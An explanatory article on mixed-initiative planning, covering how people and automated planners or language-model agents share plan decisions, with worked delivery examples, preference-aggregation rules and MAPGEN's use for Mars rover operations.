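# Mixed-initiative planning: how people and automated planners share decisions, and when users should intervene

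## What is mixed-initiative planning?

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program build a plan together. Each contributes decisions, and either may take the lead. A plan is a set of actions, with their order or timing, meant to achieve stated goals, and a planner is a program that searches for such a plan. Serious research on the subject began in the 1990s, largely under US military and NASA programmes. The approach has returned in the 2020s in a different form, in software agents that write out their next steps and wait for the user to agree.

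### A small delivery problem

A van leaves a depot at 9:00 with three parcels, one each for a clinic, a school and a bookshop. The three goals are that the clinic, the school and the bookshop each end up with the right parcel. The available actions are driving from one place to another and handing over a parcel. A planner needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes, called a domain model. Handing over the clinic's parcel requires the van to be at the clinic with the parcel on board. Afterwards the parcel is at the clinic and no longer in the van. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from firefighting, in which sending an ambulance to a site requires a free ambulance at the hospital and a road between the two places. Afterwards the ambulance is at the site.

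Suppose the drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to the clinic, 10 to the school and 15 to the bookshop. Clinic to school takes 15 minutes, clinic to bookshop 10, and school to bookshop 20. If unloading takes no time and the van may end its round anywhere, there are six possible plans:

| Order of stops | Driving time | Van reaches the clinic at |
|---|---|---|
| School, clinic, bookshop | 35 min | 9:25 |
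| Bookshop, clinic, school | 40 min | 9:25 |
| School, bookshop, clinic | 40 min | 9:40 |
| Clinic, bookshop, school | 50 min | 9:20 |
| Bookshop, school, clinic | 50 min | 9:50 |
| Clinic, school, bookshop | 55 min | 9:20 |

An objective function is a formula that scores each plan, and the planner looks for the plan with the best score. Here the score is total driving time, so the first plan is best. Suppose the clinic's parcel holds medicine that must arrive by 9:20. That is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Only two of the six plans meet it, and the better one takes 50 minutes, so the deadline adds 15 minutes of driving. The bookseller would also like the books by 9:30. That is a preference, a condition that improves a plan when met but isn't required.

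Anyone can list the six possible plans for three stops, but ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders and twenty allow more than two billion billion, so a planner has to search, which in practice means checking only some of the possibilities. In one method, local search, the program starts from a complete plan and improves it by small changes. For example, suppose we ignore the medicine deadline, and the program starts from "bookshop, clinic, school", which takes 40 minutes, and can only swap neighbouring stops. Both possible swaps give 50 minutes, so the search stops at 40 and never reaches the 35-minute plan, which visits the same stops in reverse. Practical planners use better methods, but on large problems they too can stop at a plan that no small change improves.

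A dispatcher looking at the map could help the search by suggesting trying the route backwards. The dispatcher could also add missing information, such as that a street market blocks the road outside the bookshop every Thursday morning. The domain model doesn't include the market, so more searching would not have revealed it. Much of the field's history concerns how useful each kind of help is.

### Initiative, and the 2005 definition

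Initiative is the right to make the next move in joint work, such as proposing, asking, changing or stopping. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2001) illustrates it with two phone calls to an automated pizza service. In one call, the system leads throughout, asking for the size, the topping and the crust, and the caller answers each question. In the other, the system asks about size and the caller replies that he would like a sausage pizza. The system records the topping, asks about size again, and later skips the topping question. The caller took the lead for one sentence, without any prior arrangement. Following earlier work by Novick and Sutton, the paper holds that merely taking turns, perhaps in a fixed order, is not mixed initiative.

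How to carry this over from conversation to planning is less settled. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays in which the computer scientist James Allen introduces the area, describes mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what suits it best at the most appropriate time. The problem with this definition is that it requires success, so a system that gives the user the wrong job would not count even as a bad mixed-initiative system.

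Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005), in the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, were worried that people were making blanket statements about very different systems, so they proposed two conditions for mixed-initiative planning. First, the user's and the system's contributions must interleave and converge on a solution to a single problem. Second, the division of labour must be asymmetric, meaning that the person and the computer contribute different things. The definition leaves open whether the person's contribution improves the result, which can then be measured. It also does not require the program to hold a model of its user, which they regard as a separate topic.

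A system that returns a finished plan at the press of a button does not meet the first condition. Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015), in *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, call this the canonical view of planning, in which the planner receives a fully known starting state, fixed goals and a complete model of the actions, and returns a plan ready for execution. Planning is pure inference under those assumptions, but none of them hold with a human in the loop. Knowledge of the actions is split between the person and the program, the person may be unsure of their preferences, the problem is not fully specified at the start, and the plan needs continual revision.

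The boundary is not sharp, though. A dispatcher who reads the plan, adds the street market as a constraint and runs the program again has begun to interleave. The 2005 conditions are also looser about initiative than the pizza example, because a system that strictly alternates, always proposing while the user always amends, would satisfy both conditions. Several systems that planning researchers describe as mixed-initiative work roughly this way.

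### From ARPA to TRAINS and TRIPS

Kambhampati and Talamadupula trace the first significant interest in mixed-initiative planning to NASA and to the Planning Initiative of ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. One motive, they say, was that planners of the time were very slow, so people served as a "crutch" who had to step into the program's search and help it along. In the delivery problem, the dispatcher who suggests driving the route backwards gives this kind of help.

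In a 1996 overview of the research problems, Burstein and McDermott set out requirements that would matter even with a fast planner. The person and the program should each do the work they do best. They also need suitable representations for communicating with each other, and ways to acquire and pass on authority over a planning task. Researchers can easily overlook the need to pass on authority in a laboratory, because everyone there knows whose turn it is.

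One approach to mixed-initiative planning came from Tate's work at Edinburgh for ARPA. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* treats an unfinished plan as a set of constraints on how the plan may still develop. The user and the system can both add or relax constraints, and a shared agenda lists what remains open. The user can delegate a job by putting it on the agenda, and the system can ask for the user's help in the same way. The architecture puts neither in charge, although an organisation can impose an order of authority. Tate also wanted explicit permissions, such as the right to plan one phase of an operation to a given level of detail or to execute one phase of a chosen option.

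In *The TRAINS project*, researchers at the University of Rochester set out to build a planning assistant that could hold a conversation, and they produced a new demonstration system every year. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes one of these systems, which more than 100 people had tried. The screen shows a map of cities and rail connections. The user plays a manager who has to route engines to a set of destinations by speaking, typing or pointing.

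In one recorded session, the manager names Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal and asks to send the train at Chicago to Detroit. The program draws a route through Toledo and warns that bad weather there will add five hours. The manager accepts the delay. The program then asks how to get from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the manager chooses to go through Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program's route runs through Cincinnati, where construction is causing delays, so the manager switches to Charleston and Buffalo. The question about Atlanta shows that leading the conversation is separate from making the decision, since the program raised the question but the manager chose the route.

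Ferguson and colleagues extracted a cycle of four steps from such dialogues:

1. Pick the goal under discussion.
2. Gather constraints on how to reach it.
3. Produce a concrete solution as soon as the program can do so efficiently.
4. Criticise it, correct it or accept it, then return to step 2 or move on to another goal.

The third step departed from the practice of many planners of the period, which delayed every decision as long as possible. Ferguson and colleagues compare their approach to a committee that starts from a straw man draft, because people find it easier to object to a definite proposal than to discuss an abstract one. This approach also explains why the program reported the bad news about Toledo without being asked, since no one had specified whether five hours mattered.

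The program's route planner was deliberately limited so that the manager would have to intervene. It could handle only stretches of fewer than four hops and chose among paths at random. Ferguson and colleagues argue that even a perfect route planner would have needed all the other components, since a manager may reject a plan for reasons the program was never given. They support this with an informal count of utterances in one hour of talk between two people solving problems together. Only 23% suggested courses of action, while 25% evaluated or compared options and another 13% established the current state of the world. The sample is small, and people may talk differently with a machine, but the count suggests that planning together consists mostly of work other than generating plans.

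In their experiment, sixteen undergraduates used the system after a two-minute training video, and 73 of 80 sessions ended with the routing task complete. That was impressive for novices in 1996, using a speech recogniser that was about 75% accurate. The experiment compared speech with typing. It did not compare joint planning with a person or a planner working alone, and that comparison would hardly have been fair because the planner was deliberately weakened.

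TRIPS, the successor, took on harder problems. In its main scenario, which Ferguson and Allen (1998) describe in *The Pacifica Domain*, the user must plan the evacuation of an imaginary island by truck and helicopter as a hurricane approaches, within limits of time, cost and weather. They liked the scenario because anyone can tell when the task is finished and how good the plan is, and because its difficulty ranges from trivial to more than TRIPS could solve on its own. A year later, Ferguson and Allen (1999) reported in *TRIPS* that planning from scratch was not the most important part of the system. Users could not fully specify their goals in any reasonably complex setting, and they refined plans as they discovered new constraints. Even with complete goals, a user would probably have had to start from an approximate solution and improve it, because full planning took too long. The group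 therefore accepted that the planner would sometimes miss a solution so that it could revise plans flexibly under a person's guidance.

### What each side was supposed to be good at

The case for sharing planning between people and computers has always rested on their complementary strengths, but the account of those strengths has changed over time. In 1996 Ferguson and colleagues argued that the human typically knows the high-level goals and how to achieve them, while the computer manages the many low-level details. They added that people often follow principles that are difficult or impossible to quantify. By 2005 the computer's expected role had grown. Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, who organised that year's workshop, expected computers to assist, learn, verify, generate options and control resources, while humans supplied expertise, intuition and an appropriate level of control. They wrote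 that planning by hand was expensive, error-prone and did not scale, while automated planners were hard to fit into human work for both technical and psychological reasons. They also acknowledged that few successful systems had been deployed.

Psychologists and planning researchers at Ulm and Munich later examined the human side in more detail. In *Help me make a dinner!*, Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017) review evidence that people facing ill-defined, real-world problems plan opportunistically, jumping between levels of detail, and can hold only about four to seven chunks of information in working memory. A cook planning a three-course menu to a deadline needs help with the combinations, but may realise only halfway through that cream sauce is unacceptable. Behnke and colleagues therefore treat planning as a dialogue that brings out the user's preferences, whereas an ordinary planner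 would treat it only as optimisation.

A person could help the planner in two ways in the delivery problem, and help with the search has lost more of its importance than the other kind. Kambhampati and Talamadupula note that mainstream research spent about fifteen years making planners faster, but that interest in human involvement revived because many settings need it even with a fast planner. Telling the planner about things like the street market outside the bookshop has been a more lasting reason to involve people.

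### Three arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, the program builds the plan and the user guides it with advice. An early example is the Advisable Planner, described in Myers's *Advisable Planning Systems* (1996), which was meant to accept a user's directions about both the solution and how to search for it. Grover and colleagues place TRAINS in this group, together with MAPGEN, the NASA system that helped staff write daily activity plans for the Mars rovers. They describe the planner in these systems as being in the driver's seat. That seems a little unfair to TRAINS-95, because its designers described user and system as on roughly equal ground, and in the recorded session the manager chose most of the difficult route.

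The roles can also be reversed, so that the automated planner advises the person. The person writes the plan, and the program checks it, suggests actions or warns of problems. RADAR, which Grover and colleagues designed for a fire chief, works this way. They consider this arrangement appropriate when the person is ultimately responsible for the outcome, and when the program lacks a complete model of the situation and of the person's preferences.

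In the third and newest arrangement, a language-model agent drafts the plan and the user edits or approves it. Such an agent is a system in which a large language model writes a plan and carries it out with software tools. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user and agent share a plan written as a sequence of instructions in ordinary language. The user can edit it, and nothing runs until the user presses "Accept" or types the word. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent that displays its plan and lets the user either approve it or send it back with comments. AMBIPOM, the system in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), shows the plan as an editable graph beside a chat window.

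This arrangement differs from the others in two ways. First, the user has to do some of the verifying, which the 2005 workshop organisers had assigned to the computer. A conventional planner's output at least agrees with its domain model, so the user can concentrate on what that domain model leaves out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study in which users edit a language model's plan and then help carry it out, starts from the observation that such plans can be of high quality but are not guaranteed to be correct. Second, the same system also carries out the plan. TRAINS-95 stopped after drawing lines on a map, whereas a coding agent begins changing files as soon as the user approves.

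That makes the handover of authority a practical problem again. The programming agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* originally had a planning mode in which it could read files but not change them. Sometimes it failed to leave that mode, and a person had to get it out manually. The developers replaced the mode with a planning subagent, which writes the plan and returns it to the main agent.

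### Where a person can enter

Whatever the arrangement, a person can take part at six points:

| Entry point | What the person does | In the delivery problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stating goals | Sets what the plan must achieve, and later adds, changes or withdraws goals | Adds a parcel for the library |
| Guiding search | Directs the planner towards some plans and away from others | Suggests trying the route backwards |
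| Choosing | Compares candidate plans and picks one | Takes the 50-minute plan over the 55-minute one |
| Correcting | Changes part of a proposed plan | Moves the bookshop to the end, after the market closes |
| Approving | Lets the plan go ahead, or refuses | Releases the van |
| Interrupting | Stops or redirects a plan already under way | Phones the driver because the school is closing early |

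The points are hard to separate in practice. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson label each line of an invented evacuation dialogue with the move the user is making. Within a dozen lines, the user introduces an objective, refines it, corrects the solution, undoes a step, asks how long the plan will take, compares buses with a truck, picks the buses and finally calls everything off. The program often has to work out which move the user is making. "Don't send the truck to Abyss" corrects the plan but keeps the goal of rescuing the people of Abyss, a town on the island, while "Forget about the people at Abyss" withdraws that goal. A planner that confuses the two will either abandon the townspeople or keep sending vehicles for them.

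Approval requires less of the person than the other five, and it is doubtful that it counts as mixed initiative by itself. A user who can only say yes contributes nothing to the solution, so approval alone does not meet the first condition of the 2005 definition. If the user can refuse with comments that lead to a new draft, the user's and planner's contributions interleave again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that when stakes are high, a plan needs final human approval, close scrutiny and some means of explaining it, which an "Accept" button alone does not provide.

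Either the user or the planner can start the exchange at most of these points. O-Plan already had one mode for when the user wanted to intervene and another for when the system needed the user to intervene. Similarly, a planner can prompt the user for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse instead of waiting for the user to offer guidance.

Interrupting differs from the rest because part of the plan has already happened. *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, represents the plan at time $t$ as $P_t = (C_t, U_t)$, where $C_t$ holds the completed steps, which nobody can alter, and $U_t$ holds the pending steps, which can still be edited. At 9:20, with the medicine at the clinic, $C_t$ contains the first delivery and $U_t$ the other two. If the school phones to say it is closing early, the dispatcher can still send the van there next, though this adds five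 minutes and makes the bookseller's parcel late.

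## Why can the objective not simply be written down?

Most of these entry points would matter much less if users could state their whole objective at the start, because the planner would then return the best plan and nobody would need to compare candidates or correct the result. But Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009) point out in *Human-guided search* that people often know much more about a problem than they can specify in advance. This observation covers several difficulties that have different remedies.

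### Four kinds of unstated requirement

Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons why the planner's model may lack a feature of the problem. One is that nobody thinks of the feature until they see a "solution" that violates it. Suppose the planner proposes the 35-minute round, which reaches the school at 9:10. The dispatcher remembers that the school office opens at 9:30 only after seeing that time, but would have said so earlier if asked about opening hours.

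Another reason is that the modelling language cannot express the requirement. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, 2005) reports that Mars rover scientists could require three atmospheric images to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing.

There may also be too many special cases to be worth encoding. An experienced driver knows which customers accept parcels at the back door, which of those will take one from a stranger, and what each does when the shop is shut for stocktaking. Any one of these rules is easy to write down, but writing them all down would take weeks, and most would never affect a plan.

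A fourth difficulty is that the user has not yet settled a trade-off. Klau and colleagues describe a car factory's paint shop, where the order of the cars has to serve two aims. Changing colour means washing the spray guns, so the factory saves solvent by changing colour rarely. But the assembly line that follows needs hard-to-assemble cars spread out evenly. A manager can state both aims exactly and still not know how much solvent an even spread is worth. In Klau and colleagues' system, the user settles this trade-off while guiding the search.

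Unsettled trade-offs are the hardest part of an objective to specify completely. Somebody could report the office hours, the spacing of the images and the back-door rules, given the right question and a good enough language. But there may be no answer to how much solvent a given amount of spread is worth until someone has to choose.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

If the user has named the criteria but not said how much each one matters, the planner can still rule out any plan that another plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto front.

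If the delivery problem has no fixed deadline, its plans can be compared on two criteria, driving time and when the medicine reaches the clinic. The round through school, clinic and bookshop takes 35 minutes and reaches the clinic at 9:25. It dominates both 40-minute plans and the 50-minute plan that ends at the clinic. The round through clinic, bookshop and school takes 50 minutes and reaches the clinic at 9:20, so it dominates the 55-minute plan, which gets there at the same time. That leaves two plans on the front. The dispatcher must then decide whether getting the medicine there five minutes earlier is worth fifteen more minutes of driving.

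A user who cares only about these two criteria can safely ignore the other four plans. But if the dispatcher then mentions that the bookseller wants the books early, the bookshop's delivery time becomes a third criterion. The round through bookshop, clinic and school then joins the front, because it delivers the books at 9:15 and the 35-minute plan delivers them at 9:35. So if the user has left out a criterion, a planner that discards dominated plans may discard the one the user would have picked.

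### A compromise that no weights can find

Picking one plan from the front by giving each criterion a weight and adding up the weighted scores can fail, even when the user has named every criterion.

Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two criteria, where higher is better. None of them dominates another. Give the first criterion the weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The three totals are then:

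$$10w, \qquad 4w + 4(1-w) = 4, \qquad 10(1-w)$$

The first plan scores at least 5 if $w$ is at least one half, and the third plan scores more than 5 if $w$ is smaller. The middle plan always scores 4, so it never scores highest, whatever the weights.

Yet many people would choose the middle plan, for instance if each score measures how well a plan serves one of two customers and a zero means that customer gets nothing. Maximising the lower of the two scores selects the middle plan, because its lower score is 4 and the other plans' is 0. A user who tries different weights will see the chosen plan switch from one extreme to the other at $w = 0.5$, and may conclude that no compromise exists.

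This is because the two extreme plans average (5, 5), and a plan that scores below that average on both criteria never has the highest weighted sum. If the middle plan scored (6, 6), any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The weighted sum can be reasonable even here. If the same choice comes up every morning, alternating between the extreme plans gives each customer an average of 5, which is better than 4. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether customers can tolerate getting nothing every other day. If they can't, a different formula, such as "the worse of the two scores", can still capture the user's wishes. But someone has to choose the formula, and a designer who asks users only for weights has already chosen the weighted sum for them.

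### Four ways to combine preferences

*Strategies for Global Optimization of Temporal Preferences* (Morris, Morris and colleagues, 2004) compares four rules for combining many small preferences into one judgement about a whole schedule. Each preference assigns a value to the time between two events.

- The weakest-link rule compares plans by their lowest value alone.
- The Pareto rule keeps every plan that no other plan dominates.
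- The utilitarian rule adds up the values and prefers the highest total.
- The stratified egalitarian rule works with a kind of poverty line. A new plan beats an old one if, for some position of the line, at least one value below it rises, no value below it falls, and no value at or above it drops below.

Under the last rule, values above the line may fall as long as they don't cross it.

Suppose the clinic, the school and the bookshop each give marks out of 10 to four imaginary plans:

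| Plan | Clinic | School | Bookshop | Lowest mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 18 |

The utilitarian rule selects A. The weakest-link rule rejects A because the clinic gets only 3, but leaves B, C and D tied. The Pareto rule discards only B, which C dominates. The stratified egalitarian rule selects C. With the line at 4, C beats A because the clinic rises from 3 to 4 and nobody falls below the line. With the line at 5, C beats D because the school rises from 4 to 5 while the bookshop, which drops from 10 to 7, stays above the line.

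The tie between B, C and D is a weakness, since B is plainly worse than C. *Tractable Pareto Optimization of Temporal Preferences* (Khatib and colleagues, 2003) notes that the weakest-link rule has limited practical use because it gives no reason to improve any value except the worst. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that takes two measurements, one lasting three units of time and the other lasting one. The processor has to be on during both and should otherwise be off to save power. The long measurement determines the worst value, so under the rule, running the processor for three units during the short measurement is no worse than running it for one.

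The other disagreements are not technical. Choosing A over C gives the clinic one mark fewer, the school four more and the bookshop two more. People may disagree about whether that is a good exchange or an unfair one, and no further fact about roads or parcels will settle the question. The essays in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* discuss the work of the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi and the liberal egalitarian philosopher John Rawls, who disagreed about a much larger version of this question.

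Adding up the marks also involves a judgement, because it treats one mark from the clinic as equal to one from the bookshop. If the clinic's marks count ten times as much, because it is waiting for medicine, D wins with 54 points against 48 for A. The Pareto rule needs no such comparison between parties, but it leaves three plans to choose from. *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs* (Garner, Reed and Keller, 2016) similarly argues that in climate policy it may be impossible to reconcile all the stakeholders' conflicting preferences, so analysts need to set out the trade-offs explicitly.

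Speed of computation also influences the choice of rule. Khatib and colleagues had a fast algorithm that applied the weakest-link rule repeatedly. At each step, it made the lowest preference value as high as possible, locked in the preferences stuck at that value, and went on to optimise the rest. It returned only some of the plans on the Pareto front. Morris and colleagues later defined the stratified egalitarian rule and proved that it describes exactly the plans that the algorithm returns. They also showed that linear programming, a standard and efficient method, finds the utilitarian plan when the preferences have a suitable shape. A user who sees only the finished schedule cannot tell that another rule would have produced a different one.

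### The case for specifying first

Utility theory gives serious support to the opposing view, that the objective can be written down. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function. Such a person has an objective function even if they can't state it, and the task is to find it by asking good questions.

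Structured preference elicitation tries to write down the objective before planning starts. For example, an analyst might ask a dispatcher whether they would accept fifteen more minutes of driving to get the medicine there five minutes sooner. If the dispatcher says yes, and the trade-off is a steady rate, each minute gained for the medicine is worth at least three minutes of driving. The planner can then reuse that rate in later plans. A series of such questions can cover many criteria, and the analyst can check the answers for contradictions. Users who instead react to plans on a screen may be swayed by whichever plan appears first.

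Another approach is to learn the objective from past choices. If the dispatcher accepts the 50-minute plan when the 35-minute plan was available, that gives the program the same information as an answer to the question. But one choice can fit several objectives. Perhaps the dispatcher only wanted to catch a nurse who leaves the clinic at 9:20. A program that has learned a rate of three minutes of driving per minute gained would then accept half an hour of extra driving to arrive at 9:10 instead of 9:20, with no benefit to anyone. More choices would help the program distinguish a deadline from a rate, but only if its designer allowed for deadlines.

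### How well do language models translate wishes?

Language models remove a different obstacle, which is that few people can write in a planner's formal language. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Planners can also work with goals in temporal logic, which describes how things change over the course of a plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "never bring kids shopping", which becomes $\Box\,\neg at(kid, store)$, meaning that the child is not at the store at any step of the plan.

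Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six LLMs from 2025 on 90 goals, mostly of the kind that video game testers write. Staff at their company wrote the goals in everyday language, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain models. By design, the domain models could express only 45 of the goals, and the correct answer for the rest was that they could not be expressed. The LLMs got between 92% and 96% right.

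The errors on the inexpressible goals are more worrying. The language models produced a formal goal anyway in two to four of the 45 cases, depending on the model. The planner would then have pursued something the tester had not asked for, and the tester might not have noticed. An earlier version of the prompt caused many more of these errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. Even a perfect translator could only report the problem, because someone would still have to extend the domain model.

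In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) set models the larger task of translating the whole problem, including the objects and the starting state. Progress has been fast. On one set of classical problems, which involve no durations or quantities, the small model GPT-4.1-mini, given no worked example, produced a translation equivalent to the reference in 27% of cases. GPT-5.5 managed 93% and Claude Opus 4.7 managed 100%. Across all the classical problems where Rosa and colleagues could check equivalence, the two stronger models scored between 93% and 100%.

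On problems with durations and quantities, the system accepted 93% to 100% of the translations from the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The system accepted translations that were well formed, fitted the domain model and led to a valid plan, if a language model also judged them faithful to the description. The matching test is strict and requires the same objects, facts, goals and objective function, though names can differ, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a translation is wrong. Still, typical errors on these problems included missing or incorrect objective functions, and the objective is the part a user would most want to get right.

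The checks can't show how many of the mismatches matter. A planner can correctly solve the wrong problem, so testing whether a translation is executable, as the benchmark in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does, doesn't establish that the translation is faithful. The critic was supposed to catch unfaithful translations, but when Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, its judgments matched theirs on 13. It had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model may well do better.

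Both studies gave the language model a finished domain model and input from a user who had already decided what to say. Rosa and colleagues note that most of their descriptions were fairly formal and close to the structure of PDDL. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) cites earlier evidence that highly explicit descriptions improve accuracy. High scores on such descriptions show that users no longer need to learn PDDL, but we can learn little from them about wishes that users have left out.

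Less evidence comes from people in the middle of planning. Fouilhé and colleagues built a planning tool that translates both questions and new goals. In a sample of 100 user questions, it correctly identified both the type and the topic of 91. They switched off the translation of new goals during the study so that all participants would face the same task, and did not evaluate it.

### Smith's argument for alternating

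In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), David E. Smith, a researcher at NASA, argues that specification and planning have to alternate. He had in mind the meetings at which scientists and engineers decided what a Mars rover should do the next day. Smith writes that the scientists start without a clear idea of what is achievable, what their goals should be, how much each goal is worth or what they prefer. They find out by proposing options and examining them, whereas the canonical view of planning assumes that they arrive with fixed goals.

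The scientists can't tell which goals are worth having until they see plans, but the planner needs goals to produce a plan. Smith therefore wants the planner involved much earlier, while the scientists are still deciding on their goals. They would look at a draft plan, say what to keep and change, and get another draft.

Smith expects structured questioning to work badly because it would probably annoy the scientists and converge very slowly, and because they may not know some of their own preferences or what those preferences imply. Smith favours example critiquing, in which the system shows a plan and the user's complaints reveal further preferences. A scientist might ask to keep three activities but do one of them before 4 pm. PDDL's third version can express some requests like this, but Smith calls it awkward for the purpose and doubts that existing planners could handle them efficiently.

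Two of Smith's observations also count against learning from choices. The scientists rarely preferred one whole plan to another, and instead picked out parts to keep or change. Their preferences also depended heavily on the rover's state, the available resources and the other goals under consideration, and shifted as the science progressed. Their past choices may therefore be poor evidence of what they currently want.

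All this rests on experience with rover operations. Smith's paper sets out research challenges and reports no experiment, so its claim that questioning would be slow and annoying is an informed guess. The claim also predates language models, which can ask follow-up questions in plain words and understand rambling answers.

### If elicitation improves

If elicitation becomes very good, forgotten requirements should become less common, because a capable interviewer, human or machine, will think to ask when the school office opens. Designers can also fill gaps in the language. Bresina and colleagues extended their constraint editor to accept preferences about timing after the rover mission had shown the need for them. Users could state exceptions in ordinary speech as special cases come up, though this already means returning to the specification after seeing a plan.

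Better translation can't help a user who hasn't settled a trade-off. Users could in principle settle their trade-offs before planning starts, since how much extra driving a faster delivery of medicine is worth doesn't depend on the street map. But the number of possible trade-offs is enormous, and few of them ever matter. The dispatcher has to weigh five minutes against fifteen only because these roads put those two plans on the Pareto front. On a different map, one plan might dominate all the others, and the dispatcher wouldn't need to make that comparison. Some planning has to happen before anyone can tell which questions are worth asking. This seems to be the part of the case for alternating that is hardest to refute, and it holds even for a user with perfectly consistent preferences.

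Smith later gave another reason, which would hold even if better elicitation gave the planner a perfect objective function. In *Interview with David E. Smith*, conducted by Bercher and Höller, he explains that the rover plans were so complex that the people responsible struggled to follow large changes, so planning had to proceed in small steps.

The argument is much weaker for narrow, recurring problems, where a written objective can work for years if conditions stay the same. In the same interview, Smith describes a program that chose operating modes for the International Space Station's solar arrays within limits on power, heat and structural stress. Engineers could write that problem down, and flight controllers used the program from 2006 to 2014. NASA retired it when changes in the use of the Russian thrusters altered the constraints so much that the program would have needed substantial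 modification.

User studies have not yet tested the central claim, that people work out what they want by looking at plans. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool for Smith's process on the assumption that users' preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit a utility function. But their participants, six planning researchers, had no stake in the imaginary deliveries they were planning. Eifler and Hoffmann therefore gave every goal a numerical value, which they acknowledge contradicts their assumption. This meant that participants had a complete objective from the start. Fouilhé and colleagues did the same with 131 people who planned a family's afternoon, and paid a bonus for high totals.

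A direct test would have people plan something of their own. Researchers would elicit each person's preferences as thoroughly as they could, then show the person the resulting plan and count the requirements he or she added or changed. If good questioning brought that number close to zero, there would be much less reason to alternate.

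## What did the Mars rover planners hand to the machine?

The rover meetings that Smith described supplied input to MAPGEN, a mixed-initiative planner that NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had developed together. Ground staff used it to write daily plans for Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. They let the program enforce the rules and fit in activities they had selected, but they rarely let it write a whole plan.

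### The daily deadline

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The mission wanted to send both rovers new commands every sol, based on the latest data, which left 19.5 hours for work on the ground. According to Bresina and colleagues, the team first assessed the rover's state and surroundings, and the scientists then chose what they wanted to observe. They still had only rough figures for the rover's energy and other resources, so the mission encouraged them to request more than would fit so that no capacity would go unused.

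A human planner, called the Tactical Activity Planner, combined these requests with the engineers' own, such as a heater test, into a detailed plan. The plan had to obey the flight rules, which limit how staff may operate the rover. A rule might, for example, forbid moving the arm while the rover drives. The human planner then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and sometimes asked for changes. The presenter had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. The team then had to turn the plan into low-level commands, check them and transmit them.

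Spacecraft teams had traditionally done this planning by hand, with software that simulated a finished plan and flagged broken rules. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In older tools, the user can schedule the picture for any time and gets a warning if the time is wrong. In MAPGEN, the user can drag the picture only as far as the edge of the permitted period.

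### Three activities and their times

MAPGEN treats each activity as an interval with a start time and an end time, and it can leave both undecided. Most of its constraints limit the difference between two times:

$$a \le t_j - t_i \le b$$

A set of times linked only by constraints of this form is a simple temporal network. Consider an invented morning with three activities:

- Calibrating an instrument on the arm takes 60 minutes and can't start before 10:00.
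- The drive takes 90 minutes and must end by 13:30.
- Photographing the new surroundings takes 20 minutes and must start no more than 30 minutes after the drive ends.

Calibration moves the arm, so it can't overlap with the drive. It must come either before or after, but a simple temporal network can't represent that choice. The planner therefore picks an order, such as calibration first, and adds it as a constraint. Bresina and colleagues call this an expedient constraint because the planner could equally have chosen the other order.

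The program can now work out when each activity may start. The drive must begin by 12:00 to end by 13:30, so the calibration must begin by 11:00. The last column gives one legal plan, which the user sees on the screen:

| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start | Start on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 10:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 |
| Drive | 11:00 | 12:00 | 11:15 |
| Photographs | 12:30 | 14:00 | 13:00 |

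Any time within these ranges belongs to at least one legal plan, but not every combination is legal. For example, the calibration and the drive can't both start at 11:00. When the user fixes one time, the program recalculates the ranges of the others. A plan whose times are still open is called a flexible plan, and the screen displays one version of it.

### Moving an activity

Suppose the human planner uses a constrained move to drag the calibration to 10:30. The calibration now ends at 11:30, so MAPGEN moves the drive from 11:15 to 11:30. The drive then ends at 13:00, so the photographs can stay at that time. If the human planner keeps dragging, the calibration stops at 11:00, because starting it any later would make the drive miss its deadline.

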